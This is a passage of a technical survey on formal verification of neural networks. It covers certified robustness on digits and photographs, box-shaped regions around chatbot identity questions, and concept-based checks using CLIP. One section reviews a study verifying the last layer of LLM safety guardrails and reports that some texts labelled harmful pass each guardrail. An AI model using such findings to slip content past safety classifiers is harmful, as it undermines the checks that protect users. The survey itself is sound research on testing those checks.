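Their experiments showed the same tradeoff. They trained a series of networks to resist alterations of increasing size, up to 0.4, and the more resistant networks agreed less often with people on the altered digits. Even a network trained to resist alterations of 0.2 did worse than an ordinary one on alterations of 0.3 or more. On images where the program had changed the digit with an alteration of 0.3, the ordinary network agreed with people 33 per cent of the time, and a network trained to resist alterations of that size never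 did. That comparison rests on only about 20 images, but it is consistent with the trend across the series.

Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because the test images come from the same collection as the training images. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and in that collection even a crude feature like the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8. Tramèr and colleagues call such features overly robust, meaning that they predict the label well in the collected data and are hard to disturb, but have little to do with what people mean by the digit.

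A simplified version of their model shows how this affects a certificate. The label is +1 or −1. One feature always equals half the label, and its sign defines the right answer. A second feature equals +1 or −1 and matches the label in 99 per cent of the collected examples, but it is nearly unrelated to the label in the wider world. A classifier that uses the first feature can withstand changes of up to 0.5, while one that uses the second can withstand changes of up to 1 and still scores 99 per cent on the test set. Choosing the classifier with the larger certified radius would therefore select the one that uses the wrong feature.

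The same could happen with the pedestrian probe. If the encoder gives larger values to the stripes of a crosswalk than to the person on it, a probe that detects stripes may get a larger radius than one that detects people.

Directions that a classifier ignores also cause trouble. Jacobsen and colleagues studied an artificial task in which a classifier had to decide which of two concentric spheres a point was on. The spheres were in 500 dimensions and had radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier ignored 10 of the 500 coordinates but was right on nearly all test points. Changing only the ignored coordinates could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's answer. A linear probe on 512 numbers ignores 511 dimensions, because movement at right angles to w doesn't affect its score. If the intended concept depends on any of those dimensions, the probe cannot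 detect that part of it.

Vilucchio and colleagues make part of this exact for a linear classifier when the truth is also linear. They calculate how large an alteration must be to flip the classifier's answer while leaving the true score unchanged. The required size is the classifier's margin divided by the length of the part of w at right angles to the true direction. In the two-number example, the truth depends only on the first coordinate, so that part of w is (0, 4) and the required move is 12/4 = 3. They also show that for a typical imperfect classifier in many dimensions, almost every input has such an alteration within a fixed distance. Both results assume the true direction is known, but nobody knows it for a concept like "pedestrian ahead".

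### Certificates on wrong answers

A verifier also can't supply the other premise, that the classifier labels the image at the centre of the ball correctly. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) describes altered images that still looked natural but received the wrong label and a large certified radius. On a collection of small photographs, these radii were larger on average than those for unaltered images. Each certificate remained true, because the classifier gave the same wrong label throughout the ball.

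Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the usual description of certificates encourages misuse. The radius is the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, but papers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, an input altered to cause an error. If the classifier already mislabels the centre, that nearest input may be one it gets right. They conclude that the only reliable information a user currently gets from these methods is the absence of a certificate.

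That conclusion is too strong for ordinary inputs. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports how many photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, received a certificate, and how many were both certified and correctly classified. The certificates came from randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each input and proves a radius with high confidence. The share of certificates given to misclassified photographs can be calculated from these figures.

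| Certified radius | ResNet-50: images certified | Share of those certificates on a wrong answer | Vision transformer: images certified | Share of those certificates on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64.9% | 17.4% | 79.0% | 30.1% |
| 0.50 | 54.7% | 12.9% | 68.4% | 24.6% |
| 0.75 | 45.5% | 9.7% | 59.8% | 19.4% |

For both models, answers with a larger certified radius were more often right. A large radius is therefore some evidence of correctness on ordinary photographs, as is high model confidence. But the transformer, which certified more images at every radius, also had the larger share of certified answers that were wrong, so comparing how much the two models certified would tell a user little about how far to trust each certificate. Ghiasi and colleagues showed that the link between radius and correctness can fail when someone is trying to deceive the classifier.

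Adding more noise to certify larger radii can also make a working classifier useless. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary smoothing to a network that detects smiles in photographs. At a low noise level, 93 of 100 test images were certified and correct. At ten times that level, the smoothed classifier labeled every image "no smile". All 100 labels were certified, but only 45 were correct. Another tenfold increase in noise raised the certified radius from 0.3 to 3.0, and the classifier was still correct on the same 45 images.

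The same can happen with classifiers that work on lists of concepts such as "striped wing" instead of pixels. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) smoothed such classifiers by flipping concepts at random and found that more flipping could raise the certified radius while lowering accuracy.

### Well-separated classes

A smaller radius could still be safe. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives the best reason to expect one. The researchers measured the distance from each image in four standard collections to the nearest image of a different class, defining distance as the largest change to any pixel. In MNIST, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was 0.737, while robustness experiments typically used alterations of 0.1. In CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the smallest distance was 0.212 and the typical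 alteration was 0.031. The other two collections were also well separated once the researchers set aside a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

They then proved that separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and that the classifier chooses the class whose nearest member is closest. A point within r of a given example is at least r away from every other class, so the classifier labels it correctly, except for possible ties at a distance of exactly r. On this view, the data allow a classifier to be both accurate and robust, and the losses seen in practice come from how people train networks. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise attributes much of the difficulty to learning, and stresses how much training data robust classification needs.

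The measurements do show that some radii are too large. Two MNIST training images of different digits are 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.4 around them overlap. No classifier can label both images correctly and stay constant on both balls. A developer can run this check on any labelled collection with little computation, and it would have raised doubts about the 0.4 certificates before anyone labelled an altered digit.

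Passing the check is weaker evidence. Half of 0.737 is about 0.37, so a radius of 0.3 passes, but people saw a new digit in 21 to 26 per cent of the images altered by that much. Similarly, half the smallest separation in CIFAR-10 is 0.106, but Tramèr and colleagues cite a study in which alterations of about 0.098 reliably misled human labellers. This happens because separation is measured only between images in the dataset, and the altered images are not in it. The theorem has the same limit because it defines the right answer anywhere in a ball as the label of the example at its centre.

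Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the full distribution, and they warn that curated benchmarks may create "a false sense of security". Their typical radii of 0.1 and 0.031 are also much smaller than the ones at which people changed their answers. Aiming for a small radius can still do harm. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks that resisted only alterations below 0.1 made more mistakes on the relabelled digits than an ordinary network did. Those digits had changed by 0.3 or more, so they lie outside the small balls, and the constant-concept premise may still hold inside the balls. To establish that it does, someone has to search the balls for images that people would label differently.

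### The same premise in a latent space

The constant-concept premise is easier to check for digits because a person can look at any image in the ball. Nobody can tell from a list of 512 activations whether it shows a pedestrian, and many such lists may correspond to no scene at all. In a latent space, the premise therefore has to be a claim about which scenes the encoder maps into the ball. For example, it could be that if a scene with a pedestrian has the latent z, then no empty street has a latent within r of z.

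The developers can still measure the distance between every pair of stored latents with different labels. Half the smallest distance is an upper limit on any single radius they could apply to all the latents. As with the digits, this can show that a radius is too large but not that it is small enough.

Stronger support would require evidence that the encoder represents different scenes differently. Tramèr and colleagues cite two studies which found that networks without robustness training often give nearly the same internal features to images with different content. They also cite a more hopeful result for robustly trained networks, in which researchers had difficulty finding images of different classes that produced similar values in the final layer. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest invertible networks, which discard no information before the final layer. Invertibility alone is not enough,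 because an invertible encoder can still place two very different scenes extremely close together. The developers would need a lower bound on how far apart the encoder keeps such scenes, and a Lipschitz constant gives only an upper bound.

Another approach changes the shape of the verified region. Niazi and colleagues find the 500 nearest neighbours of an input, measure the directions in which those neighbours vary, and certify an ellipsoid that is long in those directions and thin in the others. The method works in latent spaces as well as on pixels. On a representation of concept activations, it correctly classified and certified 63.8 per cent of ImageNet test images at a noise level where ordinary smoothing achieved 0 per cent. The method assumes that short distances in the space are meaningful, which they consider more natural for some learned representations than for raw photographs.

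These regions contain more realistic variation than a ball does, but the concept can still change inside them. The neighbours are the closest examples regardless of label, so they can vary in the direction that changes the concept. In the face experiment, the classifier's task was to detect smiles, and the researchers list altered smiles and open or closed mouths among the variations their noise produces. If some of those variations turn a smile into a neutral face, a certificate that the classifier's output stays constant across them proves that it misclassifies some faces. Checking this would require labelling faces from inside the ellipsoid.

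### How many labels a covering would need

Even if the developers could establish the constant-concept premise for every ball of radius 0.5 around a labelled latent, they could not label enough latents to cover the whole latent space with such balls and so prove the semantic claim outright. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius raised to the power d, so a ball of radius 0.5 has (1/2)^d times the volume of a ball of radius 1. Covering the unit ball in 512 dimensions would therefore take at least 2⁵¹² of the smaller balls, or about 10¹⁵⁴, each with its own labelled scene at the centre. With a radius of 0.9, the minimum is still about 3 × 10²³. Faster verifiers would not reduce the number of labels needed.

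The number falls sharply if real latents occupy only a small part of the space. Niazi and colleagues build their method on the common finding that data lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. If the latents of all relevant scenes filled a flat ten-dimensional slice of the unit ball, covering them would take at least 2¹⁰ (about a thousand) and at most 5¹⁰ (about ten million) balls of radius 0.5. A thousand is a realistic number to label. With 20 dimensions, the range is about a million to 10¹⁴. A curved surface, or latents scattered some way off it, would need more.

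Even in the ten-dimensional case, the developers have to know that the scenes they collected reveal the whole surface. A kind of scene they never recorded may have latents outside every ball. They also can't place the centres freely, because each has to be the latent of an actual scene, and they will collect thousands of nearly identical latents from common scenes before they get one from a rare scene. If they can accept a small error rate instead of a guarantee for every latent, they don't need a covering, because they can estimate that rate from randomly drawn labelled cases in any number of dimensions.

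## Text classifiers verified over regions of an embedding space

Covering a latent space would take fewer labels if each verified region held many inputs with the same meaning. For text, a developer can build such a region by labeling one sentence, collecting rewordings of it, and drawing a region around their latents. A verifier can then check whether the classifier gives the same answer throughout the region.

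Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, tried this on questions about whether a chatbot is human. Proposed laws would require a chatbot to disclose that it is a machine whenever a user asks, and users may ask in many ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?" Casadio and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise such questions. A language model serves as the encoder and turns each sentence into thirty numbers. Language researchers call this latent an embedding, and the latent space an embedding space. The classifier is a probe with 128 ReLUs, and it labelled 93.57 per cent of test sentences correctly.

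### The embedding gap

Any list of pixel values is an image, even if it shows nothing recognisable. A text encoder maps every sentence to a point in the embedding space, but most points in that space do not correspond to any sentence. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term for a second problem, that an encoder may place sentences with different meanings close together.

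In one of their examples, the chatbot Vicuna reworded "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the user is talking to a machine. If the rewording's embedding lies in a region where the classifier provably answers "identity question", the classifier provably misclassifies it. People can't inspect the region for such errors, as they did with the altered digits, because they can't turn points in the region back into sentences.

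### A box around a question and its rewordings

A geometric subspace is defined by distance alone. In this study it is a cube that extends a fixed distance ε from a sentence's latent in each coordinate. A semantic subspace encloses the latents of a sentence and several rewordings, so its shape depends on how the encoder responds to changes in wording.

The researchers build each region from a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" A program produces six variants, which respectively drop a word, repeat a word, add a "not", change the number of a verb, change the tense of a verb, and swap neighbouring words. The encoder turns each of the seven sentences into a latent. The lowest and highest values of each coordinate among the seven latents set the sides of a box. The researchers also rotate the axes to follow the directions in which the latents vary most, which makes the box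 tighter. Repeating this for every identity question in the training data gives 3,400 boxes, and a verifier then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout each one.

Such a box contains much more than seven sentences. Suppose three rewordings had the latents (1, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). Their box runs from 1 to 3 in both coordinates, so it includes the corner (3, 3), which combines coordinates from two different sentences. A box in thirty dimensions has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion. All mixtures of the seven latents lie in a flat slice of at most six dimensions, so they make up almost none of the box. Casadio and colleagues would prefer the convex hull, which contains exactly those mixtures, but computing it in so many dimensions is infeasible.

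### How much verifies, and how much it covers

*NLP Verification*, a 2024 preprint by Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, reports two measures for the identity questions and for a collection of medical questions, which a chatbot might need to recognise to avoid giving medical advice. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier finds a proof. Generalisability is the share of newly generated rewordings whose latents fall inside at least one region. The figures below come from ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier.

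| Region | Identity questions: regions verified | Identity questions: new rewordings inside | Medical questions: regions verified | Medical questions: new rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One box around the whole class | 0.00% | 50.91% | 0.00% | 37.13% |

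The verifier succeeds far more often on the smallest cubes than on any other regions, but only ten of 11,209 rewordings of medical questions fell inside one. Casadio and colleagues call such results "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". A single box around a whole class contains the most rewordings, but the verifier can prove nothing about it.

Boxes around rewordings do better than cubes of a similar size. For identity questions, the average box has about the same volume as a cube with ε = 0.05, but more boxes are verified and the boxes contain more rewordings. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 11.69 per cent of the identity boxes and 61.57 per cent of the medical ones. Training the classifier on the worst latents found in each box raised these figures to 45.12 and 82.24 per cent.

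The 47.67 per cent in the table counts rewordings in every box, including the many that weren't verified. A second, more useful experiment counted only those in verified boxes, using up to sixteen rewordings per sentence, some written by Vicuna. With the best classifier, Marabou verified 21.89 per cent of the identity boxes, which contained 21.65 per cent of the new rewordings (9,530 of 44,013). For medical questions, it verified 73.47 per cent of the boxes, which contained 70.6 per cent of the rewordings. Programs wrote all the test sentences, so the figures don't measure how many real users' questions would fall inside verified boxes.

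This is a real but limited result for a disclosure rule that forbids missing an identity question but tolerates an unnecessary disclosure. If an identity question falls in a verified box, the classifier cannot miss it, whatever else the box contains. But nearly four-fifths of the identity rewordings fell outside the verified boxes, and for those the developers have only the classifier's ordinary test results.

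### Rewordings that change the meaning

The boxes represent "questions about being a robot" only if the rewordings are still such questions. Two people checked 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences. For identity questions reworded by Vicuna, one judged that the label had become wrong in 20 per cent of cases and the other in 24 per cent. For rewordings made by simple rules, the figures were 1 and 5 per cent, with about another 10 per cent unclear. They often disagreed about which labels had become wrong, which suggests that the concept itself is not sharply defined.

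At an error rate of 20 per cent per rewording, a box that includes five of Vicuna's rewordings has about a two in three chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of including at least one that has lost the original meaning, assuming the errors are independent. A certificate for a box that includes such a rewording would prove that the classifier mislabels a sentence used to build the box.

Casadio and colleagues reduce the problem by discarding any rewording whose embedding points in too different a direction from the original's. This filter relies on the same encoder whose reliability is in doubt, so it can't catch a change in meaning that barely changes the embedding's direction.

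They also measure the embedding error, their term for the share of boxes that contain a sentence from the wrong class. They reworded the sentences that were not identity questions and checked whether their latents fell inside any box. In the worst case, three boxes contained at least one such sentence, which they report as 0.09 per cent of all 3,400 boxes. Only about 740 of those boxes had been verified, so the rate among verified boxes is closer to 0.4 per cent. The wrong-class sentences included "You a liar" and a question about whether a computer with feelings is a machine or a person. None of the medical boxes contained a wrong-class sentence.

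These rates are low, but the test can't detect the errors that the two annotators found, because it treats every rewording of an identity question as an identity question. If Vicuna's sentence about enjoying a conversation fell inside a verified box, it would count as a success for generalisability even though the classifier would be wrong about it.

### Verifying the last layer of a guardrail

A guardrail is a classifier that screens the messages going into or out of a language model and flags harmful ones. Developers usually test guardrails by red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful messages past them. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Red-Teaming* that this can only rule out the attacks someone tried. They trained three guardrails, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and verified each over a region meant to represent harmful text.

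They verified only the last layer. The language model produces a latent x for the whole text, and the last layer computes a score w·x + b, as a linear probe does. It then applies the sigmoid function,

σ(s) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ),

which turns any score s into a number between 0 and 1. The guardrail flags the text if this number exceeds a threshold τ.

The sigmoid always rises as the score rises, so the lowest output in a region occurs where the score is lowest. For a box with limits lᵢ and uᵢ, that is again a corner, with the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

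lowest score = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b.

If the sigmoid of this number exceeds τ, the guardrail flags every latent in the box. Otherwise, that corner of the box is a counterexample. The check is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates.

On a box of half-width 2 around (3, 2), the two-number pedestrian probe has a lowest score of 12 − 6 − 8 = −2, and σ(−2) is about 0.12. The box therefore passes with a threshold of 0.1 but fails with one of 0.5.

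To build the region, the researchers took 10,000 texts labelled harmful from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. They computed a latent for each text, rotated the axes to fit the data, and drew the smallest box containing all the latents. In a second version, they clustered the latents and drew a box around each cluster.

Both versions gave counterexamples for all three guardrails. The researchers tried two thresholds, one that best balanced errors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless test texts, and one set at the lowest output for any harmful text, so that none was missed. The two thresholds were the same for Llama. The counts of harmless texts in the table follow from the study's reported precision.

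| Guardrail | Threshold | Harmful test texts flagged, of 100 | Harmless test texts flagged, of 100 | Result for boxes | Probability from Gaussian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 | 6 | Counterexample | 0.55 |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100 | 59 | Counterexample | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 | 25 | Counterexample | 0.90 |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 100 | 83 | Counterexample | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 100 | 3 | Counterexample | 0.80 |

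### A probability instead of a yes or no

For the last column, which uses a different kind of region, Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to the harmful latents, describing them as one or more overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Each cloud c has a weight π_c, a centre μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ_c, which records how the coordinates vary individually and together. A weighted sum of Gaussian variables is Gaussian, so the scores from each cloud follow a bell curve with mean w·μ_c + b and variance wᵀΣ_c w. The guardrail's threshold corresponds to a score of ln(τ/(1 − τ)). The researchers calculated the fraction of each cloud's bell curve above that score, then averaged the fractions using the weights π_c.

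Suppose the pedestrian latents are normally distributed around (3, 2), with independent coordinates that each have a standard deviation of 2. The scores then have mean 12 and standard deviation 2 × 5 = 10. With a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a score of 0, the probe labels a latent drawn from this distribution "pedestrian" with probability 0.88.

The calculation is exact for the fitted cloud, but the cloud is only a model of the texts. If the two coordinates always rise and fall together, the score's standard deviation is 14 and the probability drops to 0.80. If one always rises as the other falls, the standard deviation is 2 and the probability is almost 1. This matters for Llama because 10,000 texts are too few to estimate how all its coordinates vary together, and the researchers used a mixture that ignores these correlations.

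The fit appears to be poor in at least two cases. Llama's guardrail flagged all 100 harmful test texts and BERT's flagged 86, but their modelled probabilities are 0.80 and 0.55. The test texts come from the same collection as the fitted ones, so gaps this large probably mean that the real scores do not follow the assumed curve. Counting how many of the 10,000 texts score above the threshold would estimate the same probability without assuming a curve.

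BERT rises from 0.55 to 1.00 at the lower threshold, but it also flags 59 of the 100 harmless texts. GPT-2 flags 83 at the lower threshold.

### What "harmful" rests on

The box check relies on a theorem that if the worst corner scores above the threshold, so does every other point in the box. The result relates to harm only through the choice of box, which depends on which texts someone labelled harmful. A different labelling policy would produce a different box, and the same guardrail might then get a different result.

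The researchers trained the guardrails on AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset with its own labels, but built the regions from ToxiGen. If the two datasets label harm differently, a guardrail could reproduce its training labels perfectly and still fail on a ToxiGen region. The regions also cover only the kinds of harm in ToxiGen, so passing the check would establish nothing about other kinds, such as requests for help with weapons.

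The box also includes all the latents between and around the labelled ones. Treating them as harmful again assumes that the concept is constant, this time over a much larger region than a ball around one digit. Kezins and colleagues tested this assumption by building boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checking where the 200 test texts fell. GPT-2's single box contained 83 of the 100 harmful texts. Its precision was only 56 per cent, so at least 44 of the 100 harmless texts were inside too.

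To pass the check on that box, GPT-2's guardrail would have had to flag all of those harmless texts, so a perfect guardrail would have failed. Kezins and colleagues describe the counterexamples as "safety holes", but some of them may be latents that the guardrail should not flag.

Llama's single box had the opposite problem. It excluded most of the harmless texts but contained only 23 of the 100 harmful ones. The researchers conclude that the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide region, but much of the difference between the models comes from the number of coordinates. A new text falls outside the box if any of its coordinates is beyond the range of the 9,900 earlier texts, and the chance of this is 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. Llama's latents have 4,096 coordinates. If these varied independently, only about 44 per cent of new texts would fall inside, however compact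 the concept was. For a standard GPT-2 with 768 coordinates, the same calculation gives 86 per cent, close to the 83 per cent that the researchers found.

### Latents that no text produces

The check returns a counterexample at a corner of the box, where every coordinate is at its extreme. Different texts may have set those extremes, and probably no text has them all. Kezins and colleagues write that nobody can turn such a latent back into text, because it compresses a whole message into one vector. There are also only finitely many texts of a given length, so their latents are isolated points in a continuous space, and an exact corner is very unlikely to be one of them.

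If the guardrail flags every latent in a box, it flags those that come from real texts, so the proof holds for them even if the box also contains latents that no text produces. A refutation may not apply to any real text, because the only failures in the box may be at those extra latents. In the two-number example with half-width 2, the probe outputs "no pedestrian" only in a triangle near the corner (1, 0), which takes up about 1 per cent of the box. If no street scene has a latent in that triangle, the probe gives the same answer for every real scene in the box, even though the check fails.

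The refutation is informative only if someone finds a real input that fails. Kezins and colleagues did so by running the guardrails on the 10,000 labelled texts. The lowest outputs were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below all the thresholds. At least some texts labelled harmful therefore get past each guardrail, and any box that contains their latents must fail. This is good evidence of a fault (or of a wrong label), but it comes from ordinary testing, and the box check adds nothing once a developer has seen one labelled text inside the box score below the threshold.

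The same scores also determine the result for the convex hull, the tighter shape that Casadio and colleagues wanted. With a linear last layer, the score of a mixture of latents is the average of their scores, weighted in the same proportions, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the guardrail flags all 10,000 labelled texts, it also flags every mixture of their latents, and if it misses any of the texts, the hull fails. Verifying the hull is therefore equivalent to testing the labelled texts. A developer could guarantee a pass by leaving out the texts that the guardrail misses. This equivalence doesn't hold for the classifier in the chatbot study, because its 128 ReLUs can create a region of wrong answers between rewordings that it labels correctly.

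Unreal latents can also affect training. Casadio and colleagues trained their classifier on the worst latents in each box, whether or not any sentence produces them. In the second experiment, the trained classifier caught 98.94 per cent of the identity questions in the test set, up from 91.29 per cent. But the share of flagged sentences that were identity questions fell from 95.68 to 85.07 per cent. With a larger encoder, that share fell from 96.74 to about 63 per cent. Some extra disclosures may be acceptable for a disclosure rule. A general-purpose guardrail with the same trade-off would block many harmless messages, perhaps partly because it was trained to correct errors on latents that no message can produce.

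Deciding which latents are real requires knowledge of the encoder, which both studies leave outside the proof. Casadio and colleagues note that the best verifiers handle networks with tens of millions of parameters, while the original BERT has about 110 million. Until verifiers can handle the encoder too, a developer who gets a counterexample can search for a text whose latent lies close to it. In the two-number example, the corner (1, 0) has a score of −2 and the score changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so any scene with a latent less than 0.4 away would also get the answer "no pedestrian". A person could then check whether that answer is wrong for the scene.

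## A vision model verified against concepts read from another network

In both text studies, labelled sentences gave the verified region its meaning, and the property concerned only the classifier's output. A developer may also want to verify a property that includes human concepts, for example that whenever a network outputs "truck", its latent contains more evidence of wheels than of ears. These concepts need mathematical definitions, which Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) take from a second neural network in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*.

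### A property with words in it

Their specification language, Con_spec, has two basic statements. The statement predict(c) means that the classifier outputs class c. The other, which they call a strength predicate, has the form "wheels > ears" and means that wheels are more strongly present in the image than ears. Developers combine these with "and", "or" and "not". A typical property is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears.

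Mangal and colleagues say that a network satisfying such a property predicts "truck" for the right reasons. That claim goes further than the property, which requires only that the prediction and the concept ordering occur together. A network that recognised trucks by their cargo beds would also satisfy it if its latents happened to score higher for wheels than for ears.

The words get their meaning from a concept map, which assigns each concept a function that takes an image and returns the strength of the concept in it as a number. "Wheels > ears" is true when the function for wheels returns the larger number. The language accepts any concept map, good or bad. The predicate also only compares the two numbers, so one will still be larger for a photograph of a lake that contains neither wheels nor ears.

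### From captions to a linear probe

Mangal and colleagues built their concept map from CLIP, a network trained on images paired with captions. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and both produce latents of 512 numbers. Training pushes the latents of an image and its caption to point in the same direction. To find a direction for "metallic" without labeling images as metallic or not, the researchers wrote several captions such as "a photo of a metallic object", ran them through the text encoder and averaged the results. The strength of "metallic" in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's latent and this direction.

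They wanted to verify a different network, an image classifier called ResNet18, whose latents each contain 512 numbers. They therefore fitted an affine map, r(z) = Mz + d, from ResNet18's latents to CLIP's, choosing the matrix M and the vector d so that r(z) came as close as possible, on average, to CLIP's latent for the same image. On test images, the map accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's latents (R² = 0.786). Because this figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the missing 21 per cent matters for wheels.

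Put together, these steps produce a linear probe. Let q₁ and q₂ be the directions for wheels and ears, both scaled to length 1. Both cosines divide by the length of r(z), so that length cancels, and "wheels > ears" becomes

(Mz + d)·(q₁ − q₂) > 0.

This is w·z + b > 0 with w = Mᵀ(q₁ − q₂) and b = d·(q₁ − q₂). For example, suppose in two dimensions that the direction for wheels is (1, 0), the direction for ears is (0, 1), and the map sends (z₁, z₂) to (2z₁ + z₂ − 1, 3z₂). The predicate is then 2z₁ − 2z₂ − 1 > 0, a probe with weights (2, −2) and b = −1. These weights come from captions and the fitted map, rather than from labelled images as in an ordinary probe.

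### From images to latents

A proof about images would have to cover all of ResNet18 and CLIP's image encoder. Mangal and colleagues prove a theorem that lets a proof leave out both encoders. Let B be a set of images and E(B) the set of their latents in ResNet18. The full network satisfies a property for every image in B exactly when its head, the part that turns latents into classes, satisfies the property for every latent in E(B).

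The theorem holds because ResNet18's output class and each concept's strength depend on the image only through ResNet18's latent, which the concept map takes as input. Two images with the same latent therefore satisfy the same basic statements, and so the same combinations of those statements using "and", "or" and "not". The theorem depends on this choice of concept map. If the map instead took CLIP's own latent for each image, the verifier would have to analyze CLIP's encoder too.

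Nobody can write down E(B) exactly for the set of realistic images, so the researchers used boxes around the latents of example images, much as the text studies did.

To test the truck property, a solver searches the box for a latent z that breaks it. ResNet18's head is a single linear layer with one list of weights a and one number β per class, so every condition is linear:

- Each coordinate of z lies between the box's lower and upper limits.
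- The score for "truck" is at least as high as the score for each other class k: (a_truck − a_k)·z + β_truck − β_k ≥ 0.
- The violation ε = (Mz + d)·(q₂ − q₁) is as large as possible.

If the largest possible ε is zero or less, no latent in the box combines the output "truck" with more ears than wheels, so the property holds throughout the box (ties aside). Otherwise the solver returns a counterexample. ε only roughly measures how bad the violation is, because it grows with the length of the mapped latent as well as with the angle.

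### Trucks and cars

The images came from RIVAL10, a collection of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes such as wheels, ears and metallic. Mangal and colleagues counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70 per cent of the class's training photographs had it. Trucks have six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones, which gives 72 predicates of the form "relevant > irrelevant", and the ten classes together give 522. The researchers tried to prove only the predicates that held for more than 95 per cent of training images, and each check took a few seconds at most.

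They report results for trucks and cars. In a box around every image that ResNet18 classified as a truck, the violation was smallest for "rectangular > patterned" and much larger for "wheels > colored-eyes". A tighter box around only the correctly classified trucks reduced the violation for every property. The researchers then grouped images that activated similar patterns of neurons and drew a box around each group, 11 for trucks and 10 for cars. These smaller boxes reduced the violations further, and each satisfied a different set of properties.

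Two of the truck boxes and one of the car boxes had no violations, but each contained a single latent, so a proof over the box amounts to a test of one point. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, and they attribute many of the violations to latents in the boxes that no realistic image produces. The method reduces the computation needed to check a large network, but it does not establish that the network associates "truck" with wheels for trucks in general.

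### Testing the concept map

The researchers write that even where a property holds, their verification is "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates". They therefore tested the concept map statistically, measuring how often test images of each class satisfied that class's predicates. They reasoned that with an ideal map, nearly every truck should satisfy "wheels > ears". The rates for trucks were consistently high, except for predicates involving text on the vehicle, and the rates for the other classes were similarly high. Reading the concepts through the affine map gave much the same pattern as reading them directly from CLIP. The researchers advise against verifying any concept that CLIP represents poorly.

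The test can reject a bad map, but it can also pass one that gives a concept the wrong meaning. If the direction for "wheels" responds to vehicles in general, every truck will satisfy "wheels > ears", even if a wall hides its wheels. RIVAL10 labels the attributes in individual photographs, so a stricter test could check whether the strength of "wheels" is lower for trucks whose wheels are hidden than for trucks whose wheels are visible. Mangal and colleagues used the labels only to decide which predicates to write down.

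A follow-up by some of the same researchers provides more evidence about the map. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) used it to diagnose ResNet18's mistakes. Even among correctly classified trucks, "metallic > tail" often failed, as did comparisons between text and animal parts such as horns.

### A detector as the definition of "stop sign"

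In an earlier paper, *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) proposed using a second network to define part of the property being verified. In their example, a driving network f must slow down when a stop sign appears. They train the second network, g, which they call a specification network, to detect stop signs, and verify the property "if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate" for every image x. The verifier translates both networks into one set of constraints and searches for an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does anything other than decelerate.

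Xie and colleagues advise developers to train g on a different dataset from f, and preferably with a different architecture and training settings, to avoid systematic errors. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference detectors.

Their small experiments used handwritten digits from MNIST and ten kinds of German traffic sign reduced to 16 × 16 pixels, with networks of at most a few dozen neurons per layer. One property required the classifier to output a class whenever that class's detector output "yes". The verifier proved this for all 50 traffic-sign pairs. For digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference.

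It is surprising that all 50 proofs succeeded, because the networks were trained separately and the property covered every possible input, including noise. Another explanation could be that the detectors never output "yes", which would satisfy the property whatever the classifier does. The proofs are therefore informative only together with evidence that the detectors recognise signs. When Xie and colleagues tested the stricter property that two networks compute nearly the same outputs everywhere, it failed for every pair on both datasets.

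They also defined "realistic image" with a specification network, in this case an autoencoder, which is trained to compress and rebuild its inputs. Autoencoders usually rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly, so they restricted a property to images that the autoencoder rebuilt well. The counterexamples then looked like digits, whereas those found without the restriction were mostly noise. This makes counterexamples easier to judge, but the property then depends on one more learned definition.

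### What a proof of agreement transfers

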